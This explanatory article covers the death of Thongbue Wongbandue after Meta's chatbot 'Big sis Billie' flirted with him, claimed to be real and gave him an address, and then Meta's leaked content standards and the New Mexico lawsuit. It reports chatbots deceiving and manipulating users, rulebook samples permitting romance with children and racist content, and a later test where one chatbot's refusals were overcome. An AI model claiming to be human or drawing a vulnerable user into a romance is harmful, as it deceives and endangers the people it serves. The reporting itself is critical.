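# Meta's leaked chatbot rules and the death linked to "Big sis Billie"

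## The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published two linked investigations of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. One described an internal rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. The other covered the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey. One evening in March 2025 he set out for New York to visit Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot that he took for a woman and that had told him it was real. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later.

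Almost everything publicly known about the death comes from one article, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025), by the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz. He interviewed Wongbandue's wife and daughter separately and worked from chat transcripts that the family gave him. The article was part of the work on Meta that won Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham a 2026 Pulitzer Prize, and the original text appears in full on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

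### AI characters and the origin of Big sis Billie

An AI character is a chatbot with a name, a picture and a personality. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible replies, generates all of its messages. Meta's platforms offer thousands of these characters alongside Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users build most of them by customising a Meta template. Meta introduced a tool for this in *Create Your Own Custom AI With AI Studio* (2024) and promised that it required no technical skill.

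Chats with AI characters appear in the same inbox as chats with people. On Wongbandue's phone, Big sis Billie's messages were just above those from his family and his friends in Thailand. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that most people have far fewer friends than they would like, which Horwitz interprets as describing a very large market. In an April 2025 podcast interview, Zuckerberg said that chatbots would "probably" not replace human relationships, but would add to people's social lives once the technology improved and the stigma faded.

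Meta launched Big sis Billie in September 2023 as one of 28 AI characters. Fourteen of them were paired with celebrities, according to Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023). Snoop Dogg played a Dungeon Master, Tom Brady a sports debater, and the model and reality-television star Kendall Jenner played Billie, a "ride-or-die" older sister. Meta said it used celebrities because chatting with a character "should feel like talking to familiar people". In the same announcement, Meta promised to mark images made with two of its AI editing tools so that fewer people would mistake them for human work.

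From the start, some critics said such lifelike characters would blur the line between the real world and Meta's virtual one (Fortune, 2023). They were mainly concerned about children at the time. Meta compared the celebrities to actors playing roles in a film.

The celebrity versions' Facebook and Instagram pages went offline in the summer of 2024, about ten months after the launch, Android Authority reported. Meta said it had taken "a lot of learnings" from them. Futurism noted at the time that people could still message the characters, though AI-generated pictures had replaced the celebrities' faces. In January 2025, 404 Media found that many of the AI profiles Meta itself had created were also gone. The rest had posted nothing since the previous April, but their chat function still worked.

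A variant of Billie remained on Facebook Messenger under the name "Big sis Billie". It had a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman but opened conversations with the same words as Jenner's Billie, introducing itself as "your older sister and confidante". Meta, not a user, had created the character and its manner.

### The conversation

The exchange is about a thousand words long. It is unclear how Wongbandue came across the character. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo, and the chatbot answered it. His daughter Julie, who later read the transcript, said that every message after that was "incredibly flirty" and ended in heart emojis.

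Wongbandue at first addressed Billie as his sister. He urged her to visit him in the United States and promised her a wonderful time. The chatbot replied that he was making it blush, and asked whether he meant a sisterly sleepover or was hinting at "something more". In often garbled messages, he explained that he had had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked Billie. When he wrote that he was not going to die before they met, the chatbot said it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love".

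Wongbandue answered that they should wait and see, and meet each other first. The chatbot then offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He declined and suggested that he visit Billie instead. The chatbot claimed to be a 20-minute drive away, just across the river, and offered to leave its apartment door unlocked. Wongbandue asked if Billie was kidding and wrote that he was going to have a heart attack. He then asked repeatedly whether Billie was real.

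"I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the chatbot replied.

When Wongbandue asked where Billie lived, the chatbot gave a street address typical of American sample forms, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York. It also gave him the door code, BILLIE4U, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

By Horwitz's account, Wongbandue never expressed a wish for romantic role-play, in which the chatbot acts as the user's lover, and never initiated anything physical. The chatbot introduced the romance, but the plan to meet came partly from Wongbandue. Horwitz writes that the chatbot proposed the rendezvous. It did propose a definite one, but Wongbandue had already invited Billie to visit while he was still calling her his sister, and he also suggested that he be the one to travel. The chatbot turned a vague family visit into a date that weekend and gave him an address.

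### What the screen showed

Meta told users that they were talking to software. A notice at the top of the chat read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, but the letters "AI" stayed in view in small type below the character's name. A New York law requires chatbots to repeat such a notice at least every three hours.

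Next to the profile picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. On the page of an athlete or a politician, it means that the account belongs to the person named. On Big sis Billie's page, it could only mean that the account was a genuine Meta product, but Wongbandue could not have known from the mark alone that its meaning was different here. A small label identified Billie as a machine, but the check mark beside it suggested a verified identity, and the only disclosure written as a full sentence had scrolled out of view.

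A careful reader could still have told from the chat that Billie was a chatbot, as Julie did at once. She told her mother, Linda, "Mom, it's an AI," and Linda replied, "It's a what?" The letters "AI" help only someone who already knows that a Messenger contact can be software. Linda had no reported cognitive impairment, and she did not think of that.

### 25 to 28 March 2025

Wongbandue, known to friends as Bue, had come to the United States from Thailand and washed dishes to pay for an electrical engineering degree. Instead of going into engineering, he kept working in kitchens, in Manhattan and later as a supervisor at a hotel in New Brunswick, New Jersey. A stroke on his 68th birthday, in 2017, ended his career. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the concentration he needed to cook, even at home. Apart from his wife and children, his social life was mostly on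 Facebook, where he stayed up late writing to Thai friends many time zones away. By early 2025 he was having spells of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. Linda booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

On the morning of 25 March Linda found him packing to see a friend in New York. He had not lived there for decades, and she told him he no longer knew anyone in the city. He would not say whom he was visiting. Linda suspected that someone was luring him there to rob him. She put Julie on the phone to him, without success, then took him on an errand to the hardware store and got him talking with neighbours who were putting up new siding. Finally, she hid his phone.

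None of this changed his mind, and by early evening his son had called the police. According to Linda, the officers said they could not stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry an AirTag, a small Apple tracking device, in his jacket pocket. The Piscataway police did not answer Reuters' questions about the visit.

He left at 8:45 p.m., jogging toward the station with a roller bag. The family watched the AirTag travel about two miles and stop by a Rutgers University parking lot in New Brunswick shortly after 9:15. Linda was about to drive out to pick him up when the location jumped to the emergency room of a nearby hospital, where she had worked as a nurse until she retired.

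Wongbandue had fallen and injured his head and neck. He was not breathing when the ambulance arrived, and doctors took another 15 minutes to restore his pulse. The next day his family searched his phone. They found nothing in his calls and texts, then checked Messenger. Tests showed that he was brain dead. The family decided to end life support, and he died on 28 March. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck". Some retellings misdate the fall or wrongly place the chat on Instagram. The dates in the AI Incident Database (2025), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, match those reported by Reuters.

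### Whether the chatbot caused the death

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the case, *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), describes the death as a "direct consequence" of the system's outputs. An AI system wrote that text, and the OECD does not offer it as its official view. The word "direct" goes too far, because a journey and a fall came between the last message and the death, and the chatbot had no part in the fall.

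There is much better evidence for a weaker claim, that Wongbandue would not have been hurrying past that parking lot at night if the conversation had not happened. Linda knew of nobody he could have been going to see. His calls and texts gave no sign of another friend in New York, and the transcript contains an invitation to an apartment there. Horwitz could not ask Wongbandue himself, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the trip.

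It is less certain that the chatbot's claim to be real was decisive. Julie thinks it was. Had the chatbot not made that claim, she said, it "would probably have deterred him" from believing that a woman was waiting. The order of the messages supports her view, since he asked for the address only after asking several times whether Billie was real. But he was confused, he had already missed or misunderstood the label and the notice, and he held to his plan through a whole day of pleading. The pleading is weaker evidence than it seems, because his family did not yet know that Billie was a chatbot and argued instead about robbers and old friends who had moved away. In the published account, nobody told him that there was no woman, and he is not known to have asked anyone but the chatbot.

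His impairment explains why he believed the chatbot, since most people who received those messages would not have packed a suitcase. It does less to excuse the design, because the chatbot kept flirting after he told it about his stroke and confusion, when a person might have been more cautious.

The accident was partly chance. Horwitz's account does not establish why he fell, or whether he tripped at all, and the death certificate records his injuries but not why he was on the road. A 76-year-old man can fall on even a short walk, but the darkness, the luggage and the rush for a train on this trip each made a fall more likely. The evidence supports the conclusion that the chatbot gave a confused man a false reason to make a journey that was risky for him, and that he had a fatal accident on the way.

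### What his family and a former Meta researcher objected to

Neither Linda nor Julie opposes AI in general, and their complaints differ. Julie objects to the chatbot's deception and its invitation to visit. She could understand a company trying to hold a user's attention, perhaps to sell him something, "but for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane." It did not trouble her much that the chatbot told her father what he wanted to hear, but she asked why it had to lie.

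Linda objects to the romance. She said that many people her age suffer from depression and that a chatbot that helped someone out of a slump would be fine, but she asked what right Meta had to put "this romantic thing" into social media. If Billie told users it was software but kept flirting, that would address most of Julie's complaint but not Linda's.

Horwitz also interviewed three specialists in AI design, who largely shared the family's concerns. One of them, Alison Lee, was a researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division and resigned shortly before the company dissolved it in late 2023. She now directs research and design at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit whose guidelines for children's chatbots caution against bots that pretend to be real people, claim a special bond with the user or start sexualised interactions. Big sis Billie did the first two with Wongbandue, and its talk of kisses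 partly fits the third. Wongbandue was an adult, but Lee thinks the danger extends to adults too. She also thinks that using a chatbot to get advice without judgement, or to complain about the day, is "not inherently a bad thing" at any age.

Lee criticised social media companies' incentives. These companies have long earned more advertising money when people spend more time on their products, and she argued that the surest way to keep people coming back is to prey on their wish "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". She thought that putting chatbots in the direct-message inbox made matters worse, because years of use have taught people to regard it as a private space for people they know. This point fits the case closely, since Wongbandue kept up his friendships on Messenger. Her point about incentives concerns the whole industry, and the transcript alone cannot show why Meta's chatbot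 flirted.

### Reuters' later test and Meta's response

Reuters' own test counts against the possible defence that Wongbandue's garbled messages caused the character's behaviour. Four months after his death, a reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta AI characters. They moved from small talk to questions about the user's love life, and routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly turned them down. Unprompted, they often suggested meeting in person, and they assured the reporter that they were real people. Unlike the apartment at 123 Main Street, the place Big sis Billie proposed for a date was real. It was Blu33, a rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

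Horwitz does not say how many chats this journalist's check involved or how often the behaviour occurred, so it cannot show how common such messages were across Meta's users. It does show that the flirting, the invitations and the claims to be human recurred with a user who was not impaired, and that Big sis Billie was still arranging dates months after Wongbandue died. The content standards, as Horwitz read them, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be people or proposing to meet.

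Meta declined to comment on the death and did not address Reuters' questions about why it let chatbots claim to be real people or start romantic conversations with users. The company's only comment on the character was that it was not Jenner and did not pretend to be her. Jenner's representative also declined to comment.

The family appears not to have sued Meta. Horwitz's article mentions no legal claim, and none had become public by December 2026. Linda and Julie told Reuters they were speaking out to warn the public about exposing vulnerable people to manipulative chatbots.

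Meta has not said publicly whether people can still message Big sis Billie. According to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*, an Instagram account named "yoursisbillie" went offline after the incident. But the celebrity characters' pages had already disappeared in the summer of 2024, so the account may have gone well before Wongbandue's first message, and his chat took place on Messenger in any case. In a notice added on 10 August 2026 to its 2024 announcement of AI Studio, Meta said that people can no longer create AI characters there or edit old ones, but that existing characters and chats remain active and move to newer models. The notice does not mention Big sis Billie.

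## What Meta's content standards allowed

The content standards that Horwitz obtained were more than 200 pages long and covered both Meta AI and the AI characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta kept the document confidential, and the public knows it through the passages that Reuters quoted or described. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* reprints the main article on them.

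### How the document worked

Meta's staff and contractors consulted the content standards when they built and trained the chatbots. The entries that Reuters published give a sample user prompt, an acceptable reply, an unacceptable one, and a note explaining the distinction.

In the document, an "acceptable" reply was one Meta would tolerate, not necessarily one that was "ideal or even preferable". In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (2025), Horwitz told Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, that Meta would not adjust the model just because an acceptable reply was a little unfortunate. The samples were therefore guidance for the people training the chatbots on which replies to let pass, not scripts or orders for the chatbots to flirt with children.

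According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Horwitz called it "an operational document" that the company was using to train its model, rather than a loose set of ideas about what the rules might be. In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) found it frustrating that such documents stay secret, because they are some of the best evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave.

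### Children

Three separate provisions covered what a chatbot could say to or about a child, and press accounts often merge them.

Meta's standards allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations, but not to describe "sexual actions" to a child during role-play. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* includes a sample prompt from a high school student, with an acceptable and an unacceptable reply. In the acceptable reply, the chatbot spoke as the student's lover and narrated physical intimacy, stopping short of a sexual act. The unacceptable reply was similar but made it clear that sex would follow.

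Another provision allowed a chatbot to describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness". In the sample exchange, a user who gave their age as eight asked what the chatbot thought of them, and the reply listed as acceptable praised the child's body.

The remaining provision banned chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms indicating that the child was sexually desirable. Under the rules, a chatbot could therefore call an eight-year-old's body beautiful but not desirable. The age limit is also odd, since 13 is the minimum age for Meta's products. The ban covered only children too young to be allowed on them, and the published excerpts contain no equivalent for users aged 13 to 17. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote in his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* (2025) that Meta says it keeps children off its platforms, yet its rulebook repeatedly included hypothetical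 conversations between chatbots and children.

Merging the provisions on romance and attractiveness changes what they appear to allow. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) mentions the sample involving an eight-year-old right after romantic conversations with minors, as though it illustrated the romance rule. In the entry as Horwitz read it to Hendrix, the note on attractiveness justified the reply. The published sample of romantic role-play involves a teenager. No published sample shows a chatbot acting as the lover of a young child, although the romance rule, as quoted, applied to "a child" and set no lower age.

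### Romance with adults, false information and demeaning statements

The content standards allowed romantic role-play with adults. Horwitz read the document and interviewed people who knew how Meta trained its chatbots, and concluded that the company treated romantic overtures as a feature of the product.

The rules on facts were looser than the rules on advice. A chatbot could not encourage users to break the law, or give definitive legal, medical or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". But it could tell someone that advanced colon cancer is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals. According to the accompanying note, this was obviously wrong but allowed "because there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The two rules seem to restrict the form of a sentence more than its content. "I recommend crystals" would break the rule on advice,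 but a patient could also act on the statement that crystals are the usual treatment, which would be allowed.

A chatbot could produce content known to be false if it acknowledged that the content was false. For example, Meta AI could write an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection if it added that the claim was untrue.

The standards banned hate speech but allowed statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", such as race. In the sample request, a user asked for a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The acceptable reply made that argument from average IQ test scores and presented the conclusion as fact. Replies that dehumanised people, for instance by comparing them to animals, were unacceptable. The acceptable reply that Engadget printed has no disclaimer, so the standards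 apparently did not require one, although they did for a false story about a royal.

### Images of public figures and of violence

A disclaimer was not enough to make sexualised pictures of celebrities acceptable. The standards had separate entries for three sexualised requests about the singer Taylor Swift. Meta AI was to refuse two outright, including one for a fully naked picture. The third request was for a topless picture with her hands over her breasts, and Meta AI could instead produce an image of Swift holding an enormous fish. The document included a sample of the fish picture beside the topless one, which it marked unacceptable.

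The standards' limits on violent images mostly prohibited gore and death. If a user asked for "kids fighting", Meta AI was allowed to show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic picture of one small girl impaling another. If a user asked for a man disembowelling a woman, it could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not attacking her with it. It could also show adults, including elderly ones, being punched or kicked.

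Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material, such as the passage on race and intelligence. She distinguished a company letting a user post something troubling from the company producing it itself. She said the law has not settled what follows from that difference, but morally and technically "it's clearly a different question".

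Meta's rules were stricter for its chatbots than for its users in some cases and more lenient in others. Horwitz was fairly sure that a user could post a sexualised fan picture of Swift that Meta AI was not allowed to make. He was also confident that Meta would forbid a user from talking to a child in the romantic way it allowed a chatbot to.

### The rules applied to Wongbandue's conversation

Nothing published shows how the content standards shaped Big sis Billie's replies, so any link between the rules and Wongbandue's chat is an inference. No rule in the published text clearly forbade any of the steps that led him to leave for New York.

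Meta's content standards allowed romantic role-play with adults, and none of the published provisions required a chatbot to wait for the user to start it.

Billie then claimed to be real and offered to meet, and the document restricted neither. Horwitz had read the document and reported these omissions, which is stronger evidence than the published excerpts alone could provide.

The invented address is harder to classify. The colon cancer entry shows that a false reply could still be acceptable, but the entry about the British royal required an explicit acknowledgement that the content was untrue, and Billie gave none when it supplied the address. A strict contractor might have objected on that ground. A more lenient one could have answered that the royal entry was about made-up articles, and that the notice at the top of the chat already warned of inaccurate messages. The lenient reading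 seems more likely, given how bluntly the document stated that accuracy was not required.

None of the published provisions covers adults who show signs of impairment, as Wongbandue did, but the document is long and may contain one that Reuters did not report.

The missing rules would help explain why nobody corrected the chatbot's behaviour, since a contractor who saw a reply like this chatbot's would have had little basis for rejecting it. They do not explain why the chatbot wrote what it did. A language model can claim to be human without a rule permitting it, and Meta may have given this character instructions that nobody outside the company has seen. It is also not certain that the version Reuters saw was already in use in March 2025. In his *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri asked for every draft and version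 of the document.

### Meta's explanation

Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was authentic. He told Reuters that the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He said the company should never have allowed such conversations, and that it had clear policies for its AI characters prohibiting content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. He said the company was still revising the document, but Meta declined to provide the updated version.

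Axios' *Meta chatbot flirting with children requires investigation, senator says* (2025) quotes a statement in which Meta distinguished its policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" where teams had worked through hypothetical scenarios. Meta also told Engadget that the passages were mistaken notes, not policy.

This distinction has some merit, because the sentence about a child's attractiveness does appear to have been a note attached to a sample reply. Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* reports that Meta later described the passages as notes "added to" the underlying policy document. If someone added the notes after the lawyers and the chief ethicist signed off, the sign-off would not show that they had endorsed the notes. Markey asked Meta how examples got into the document and who approved them. The answers would settle the point, but the published excerpts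 do not include them.

But the distinction matters less to the people who used the document. A contractor deciding whether to let a reply pass would have relied on the sample and the note as policy, and both marked these replies as acceptable.

The passages also look deliberate. Whoever wrote them separated romance from sexual acts, admiration from desire, and children under 13 from older ones, and illustrated these distinctions with contrasting examples. Meta's stated policy prohibited "sexualised" role-play, and an author who took the word narrowly could have believed that romance short of sex complied with it. On this reading, the passages were a very bad interpretation of the policy, and Meta disowned them once outsiders saw them. Senior managers may sincerely regard that interpretation as an error, but it would be an error of judgment rather than an oversight.

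The timing of the removal also weakens Meta's account. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters sent its questions in early August 2025. In April, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the company's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages and included sexualised underage characters, according to a later Reuters article carried by LexisNexis. That report gave Meta a strong reason to check what its rules allowed with minors, yet four months later they still permitted romance with children. Either nobody checked, or someone did and left the permission in place. Inconsistent enforcement, the only failing Stone admitted, cannot explain this, because a chatbot that flirted with a teenager was behaving as the document allowed.

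MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* reports that at the end of August Meta acknowledged its chatbots had been allowed to talk with teenagers about romance, self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, and said it would now train them to avoid these subjects. This acknowledgment fits poorly with the idea that Meta's policies had prohibited the conduct all along. It does not flatly contradict the company's earlier statement, though, because talking about romance is not the same as role-playing it.

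### What stayed in place

Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had asked about. The permission for romantic role-play with adults stayed, as did the provisions on false information and the passage on race. Meta had no comment on the entries about race, the British royal, Swift or violence. It announced no new rule against claiming to be human or proposing a meeting. The August removals therefore changed no rule that would have applied to Wongbandue.

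That autumn, Business Insider obtained revised guidelines that contractors were using to train the chatbots and published an excerpt. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* and TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025) summarise them. The guidelines barred romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. They also barred flirting with minors and any content that described or discussed a minor in a sexualised manner. Chatbots could not advise minors on possibly romantic contact such as holding hands or hugging.

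Chatbots could still discuss child sexual abuse, for instance in academic or clinical settings. The guidelines defined "discuss" as "providing information without visualization", so a chatbot could explain abuse but not depict it. Minors could also ask for a love story in the manner of *Romeo and Juliet*, provided it was neither sexual nor sensual and neither the user nor the chatbot was a character in it. Keeping both out of the story addresses the main problem with the earlier rules, because minors can read about a romance without having one with the chatbot.

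These rules reversed the old permission for romance and appear to rule out the one for comments on attractiveness. It is less clear whether the age limit survived. TechBriefly describes the ban on sexualised descriptions as covering all minors, while Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* still lists a separate prohibition on sexualising children under 13. According to Fox News' paraphrase, Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy against "sexualized or romantic" role-play involving minors. His August statement had mentioned only sexualised role-play. If the paraphrase is accurate, Meta now explicitly prohibited romantic role-play involving minors, which the old passages had not done.

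The accounts of the leak deal with children and give no sign that Meta tightened its rules on romance with adults or on chatbots that pretend to be people. More recent evidence suggests that Meta remains permissive with adults. In *No One Is Like This*, Cole (2026) reported on a test of Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched in 2026. An adult performer who works as Vanniall posed as one of her own fans and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Muse at first refused to portray her as someone who never says no, or to invent her consent to an intimate meeting. After some more prompting, it produced a sexually explicit role-play in her likeness and escalated each advance. This was one person's experiment, and unlike Wongbandue, she steered the conversation toward sex. It is also not known whether any version of the content standards applies to Muse.

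## Internal warnings and the New Mexico court case

Meta's child safety staff objected to romantic chatbots involving minors more than a year and a half before Reuters published the content standards. Their messages became public on 26 January 2026, when New Mexico filed them in court as part of its lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. The state had obtained them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. Horwitz covered the filing for Reuters, and the Philippine broadcaster DZRH News republished his article as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

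### The messages of early 2024

Staff worried that minors might use AI characters for romance, and that adults might create characters that portrayed minors and carry on romances with them.

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of Meta's child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe it was "advisable or defensible" to create and market a product that gave adults romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that the safety staff should push to block such characters, because "it sexualizes minors".

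Zuckerberg apparently agreed with them on this point. In February an employee, whose name is redacted, wrote that Zuckerberg thought adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance. According to the same message, he also thought chatbots should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers. As relayed, that position did not rule out explicit conversations with older teenagers or non-explicit romance with minors of any age.

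According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its approach as a matter of "choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed". He also wanted to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex". That is the only loosening specified in the summary. The published excerpts do not include the proposal he was reacting to, so it is hard to tell which limits, if any, he wanted to loosen for teenagers.

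Most of the evidence about minors using romantic characters comes from March 2024. Two employees wrote to each other that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

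In an email among the court documents, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the AI characters. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, and he predicted a backlash from society.

In August 2025, before the messages came out, current and former employees told Reuters Zuckerberg was displeased that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Their recollections were anonymous, but they suggest a similar attitude to the one in the court documents, which are a different kind of source.

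### What the messages prove about Zuckerberg

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, alleged in the filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to set reasonable limits. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages or memos cited in the filing. The meeting summary is probably the best evidence of his views, because it is dated and records a particular discussion. The evidence on parental controls is weaker, because an employee was repeating what another group's managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument.

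Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users, and that adults should not be able to create underage characters for romance. The February message supports him on both points, and is good evidence against the claim that Zuckerberg wanted sexually explicit chatbots for young children. It does not rebut the complaints that he refused to give parents a way to turn the chatbots off, or that Meta was preparing non-explicit romance for teenagers.

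The state chose these documents to win a case, and the rest of the correspondence may contain reasons missing from the excerpts, such as a plan for other safeguards. The excerpts establish more firmly that two of Meta's most senior child safety officials had objected in writing by the end of January 2024, and that its staff understood by March that they were building romantic chatbots for minors.

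That makes it harder to accept Meta's later explanation that the romance passages in the content standards were an error. Zuckerberg's position, as relayed in February 2024, also restricted sexually explicit chats with minors but not romance itself. No published document links his position to the standards, and whoever wrote them may never have heard of it. Still, the permission for romance is hard to dismiss as a mistake because it matched a product under development.

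The messages have less to do with Wongbandue, since nobody in the published excerpts raised the possibility that an adult might mistake an AI character for a person. The closest connection is that Zuckerberg wanted racier conversation with adults, which is consistent with the fact that the standards still allowed romance.

### The warnings of April and May 2025

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 on sexual role-play that involved both dangers Meta's staff had discussed and included graphic descriptions of prepubescent bodies. If Zuckerberg's instruction on underage characters had become company policy, Meta was not enforcing it well 14 months later.

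The attorneys general of 28 states wrote to Meta the next month. South Carolina led the group, and New Mexico was not part of it. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025) quotes the letter's main complaint, which was that some AI characters presenting themselves as adults had engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were children, and others presenting themselves as children had done so with adult users. The letter also said that several characters made by Meta, and the "vast majority" of those made by users, had engaged in sexual scenarios with adults. Meta had approved the user-made characters and recommended them as "popular".

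According to the Alabama announcement, the letter also criticised Meta for failing to warn parents, whom it had assured that Meta AI was "safe and appropriate for all ages". Employees who wanted parental controls had argued about a similar issue in 2024.

The letter relied on "recent reporting", so it adds little independent evidence that the chatbots behaved this way. It matters because it gave Meta formal notice from the attorneys general of more than half the states.

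### The trial and the jury's verdict

Torrez sued Meta on 5 December 2023, before any of the dated chatbot messages. His original case was about the social networks. CBS News reported that state agents had set up accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. The state accused Meta of violating New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public about these dangers. It also accused the company of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public that a court can order a company to reduce.

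Chatbots became part of the case later. Meta tried to have evidence about them excluded, and it removed teenagers' access to its AI characters shortly before the trial. The chatbot testimony that the judge later cited came from the second phase of the trial, which had no jury, so it is unclear how much the jurors heard about chatbots.

The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and dealt only with the Unfair Practices Act. Hendrix (2026) reports in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* that the jurors took less than a day to find Meta liable. They counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

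The 75,000 violations were a count of people, not of separate lies or incidents of abuse. The judge had told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away had they known. For comparison, about 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 were using Instagram each month in early 2024. The verdict concerned what Meta had told young people about its platforms, and the count did not depend on whether they had used a chatbot.

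### The judgment of August 2026

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim himself in May. He ruled for the state on 6 August in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He found that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among New Mexico's young people and that their recommendation systems connected children with adult predators.

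Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. On that basis, he ordered many safeguards but refused the state's requests to change Meta's recommendation algorithms because he thought the changes would interfere too much with the product.

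Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund and to comply with measures for five years. The money is for repairing harm, though some news reports call it a fine. Of the total, $420 million goes to treatment for young people, $90 million to screening and assessment, and the rest to prevention, referrals and running the programme. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, which Biedscheid cut to five years. He also reduced the amount because other social media companies share responsibility.

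The judgment assigns none of the money to harm from chatbots, which appear in only four of its 201 numbered paragraphs. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state's own summary of its victory, lists the main reforms and the combined total of $942 million but does not mention chatbots. Calling the case a $942 million judgment over Meta's chatbots would therefore be inaccurate. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that in October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state far more in a separate privacy case.

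### What the order requires of chatbots

Biedscheid's one factual finding on chatbots is based on testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. Levine described how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions, and why this was dangerous for minors. The judgment does not cite the messages from Sinha, Davis or Clegg, or the content standards.

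The judge criticised Meta's defence more sharply. The company had spent much of the trial explaining that teenagers often get around its age checks and other safety tools. But he wrote that it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using chatbots as instructed. He thought Meta should have expected malicious or mischievous use that harmed users or others.

The order requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adult users there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a romantic or sexualised interaction with a minor. Meta's staff had identified both dangers in 2024. The order refers to Meta's chatbots in general, so it appears to cover Meta AI as well as the AI characters.

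Preventing romantic role-play is harder than prohibiting it. Meta could prohibit it with a written rule, but a language model can break its developer's rules, and a determined user can help it do so. Before the ruling, Meta's lawyers complained that the company could not "guarantee the perfection the State demands", according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*. They were referring to the state's proposed safeguards generally, but the objection fits the chatbot terms well. The order does not say how many failures would amount to a breach.

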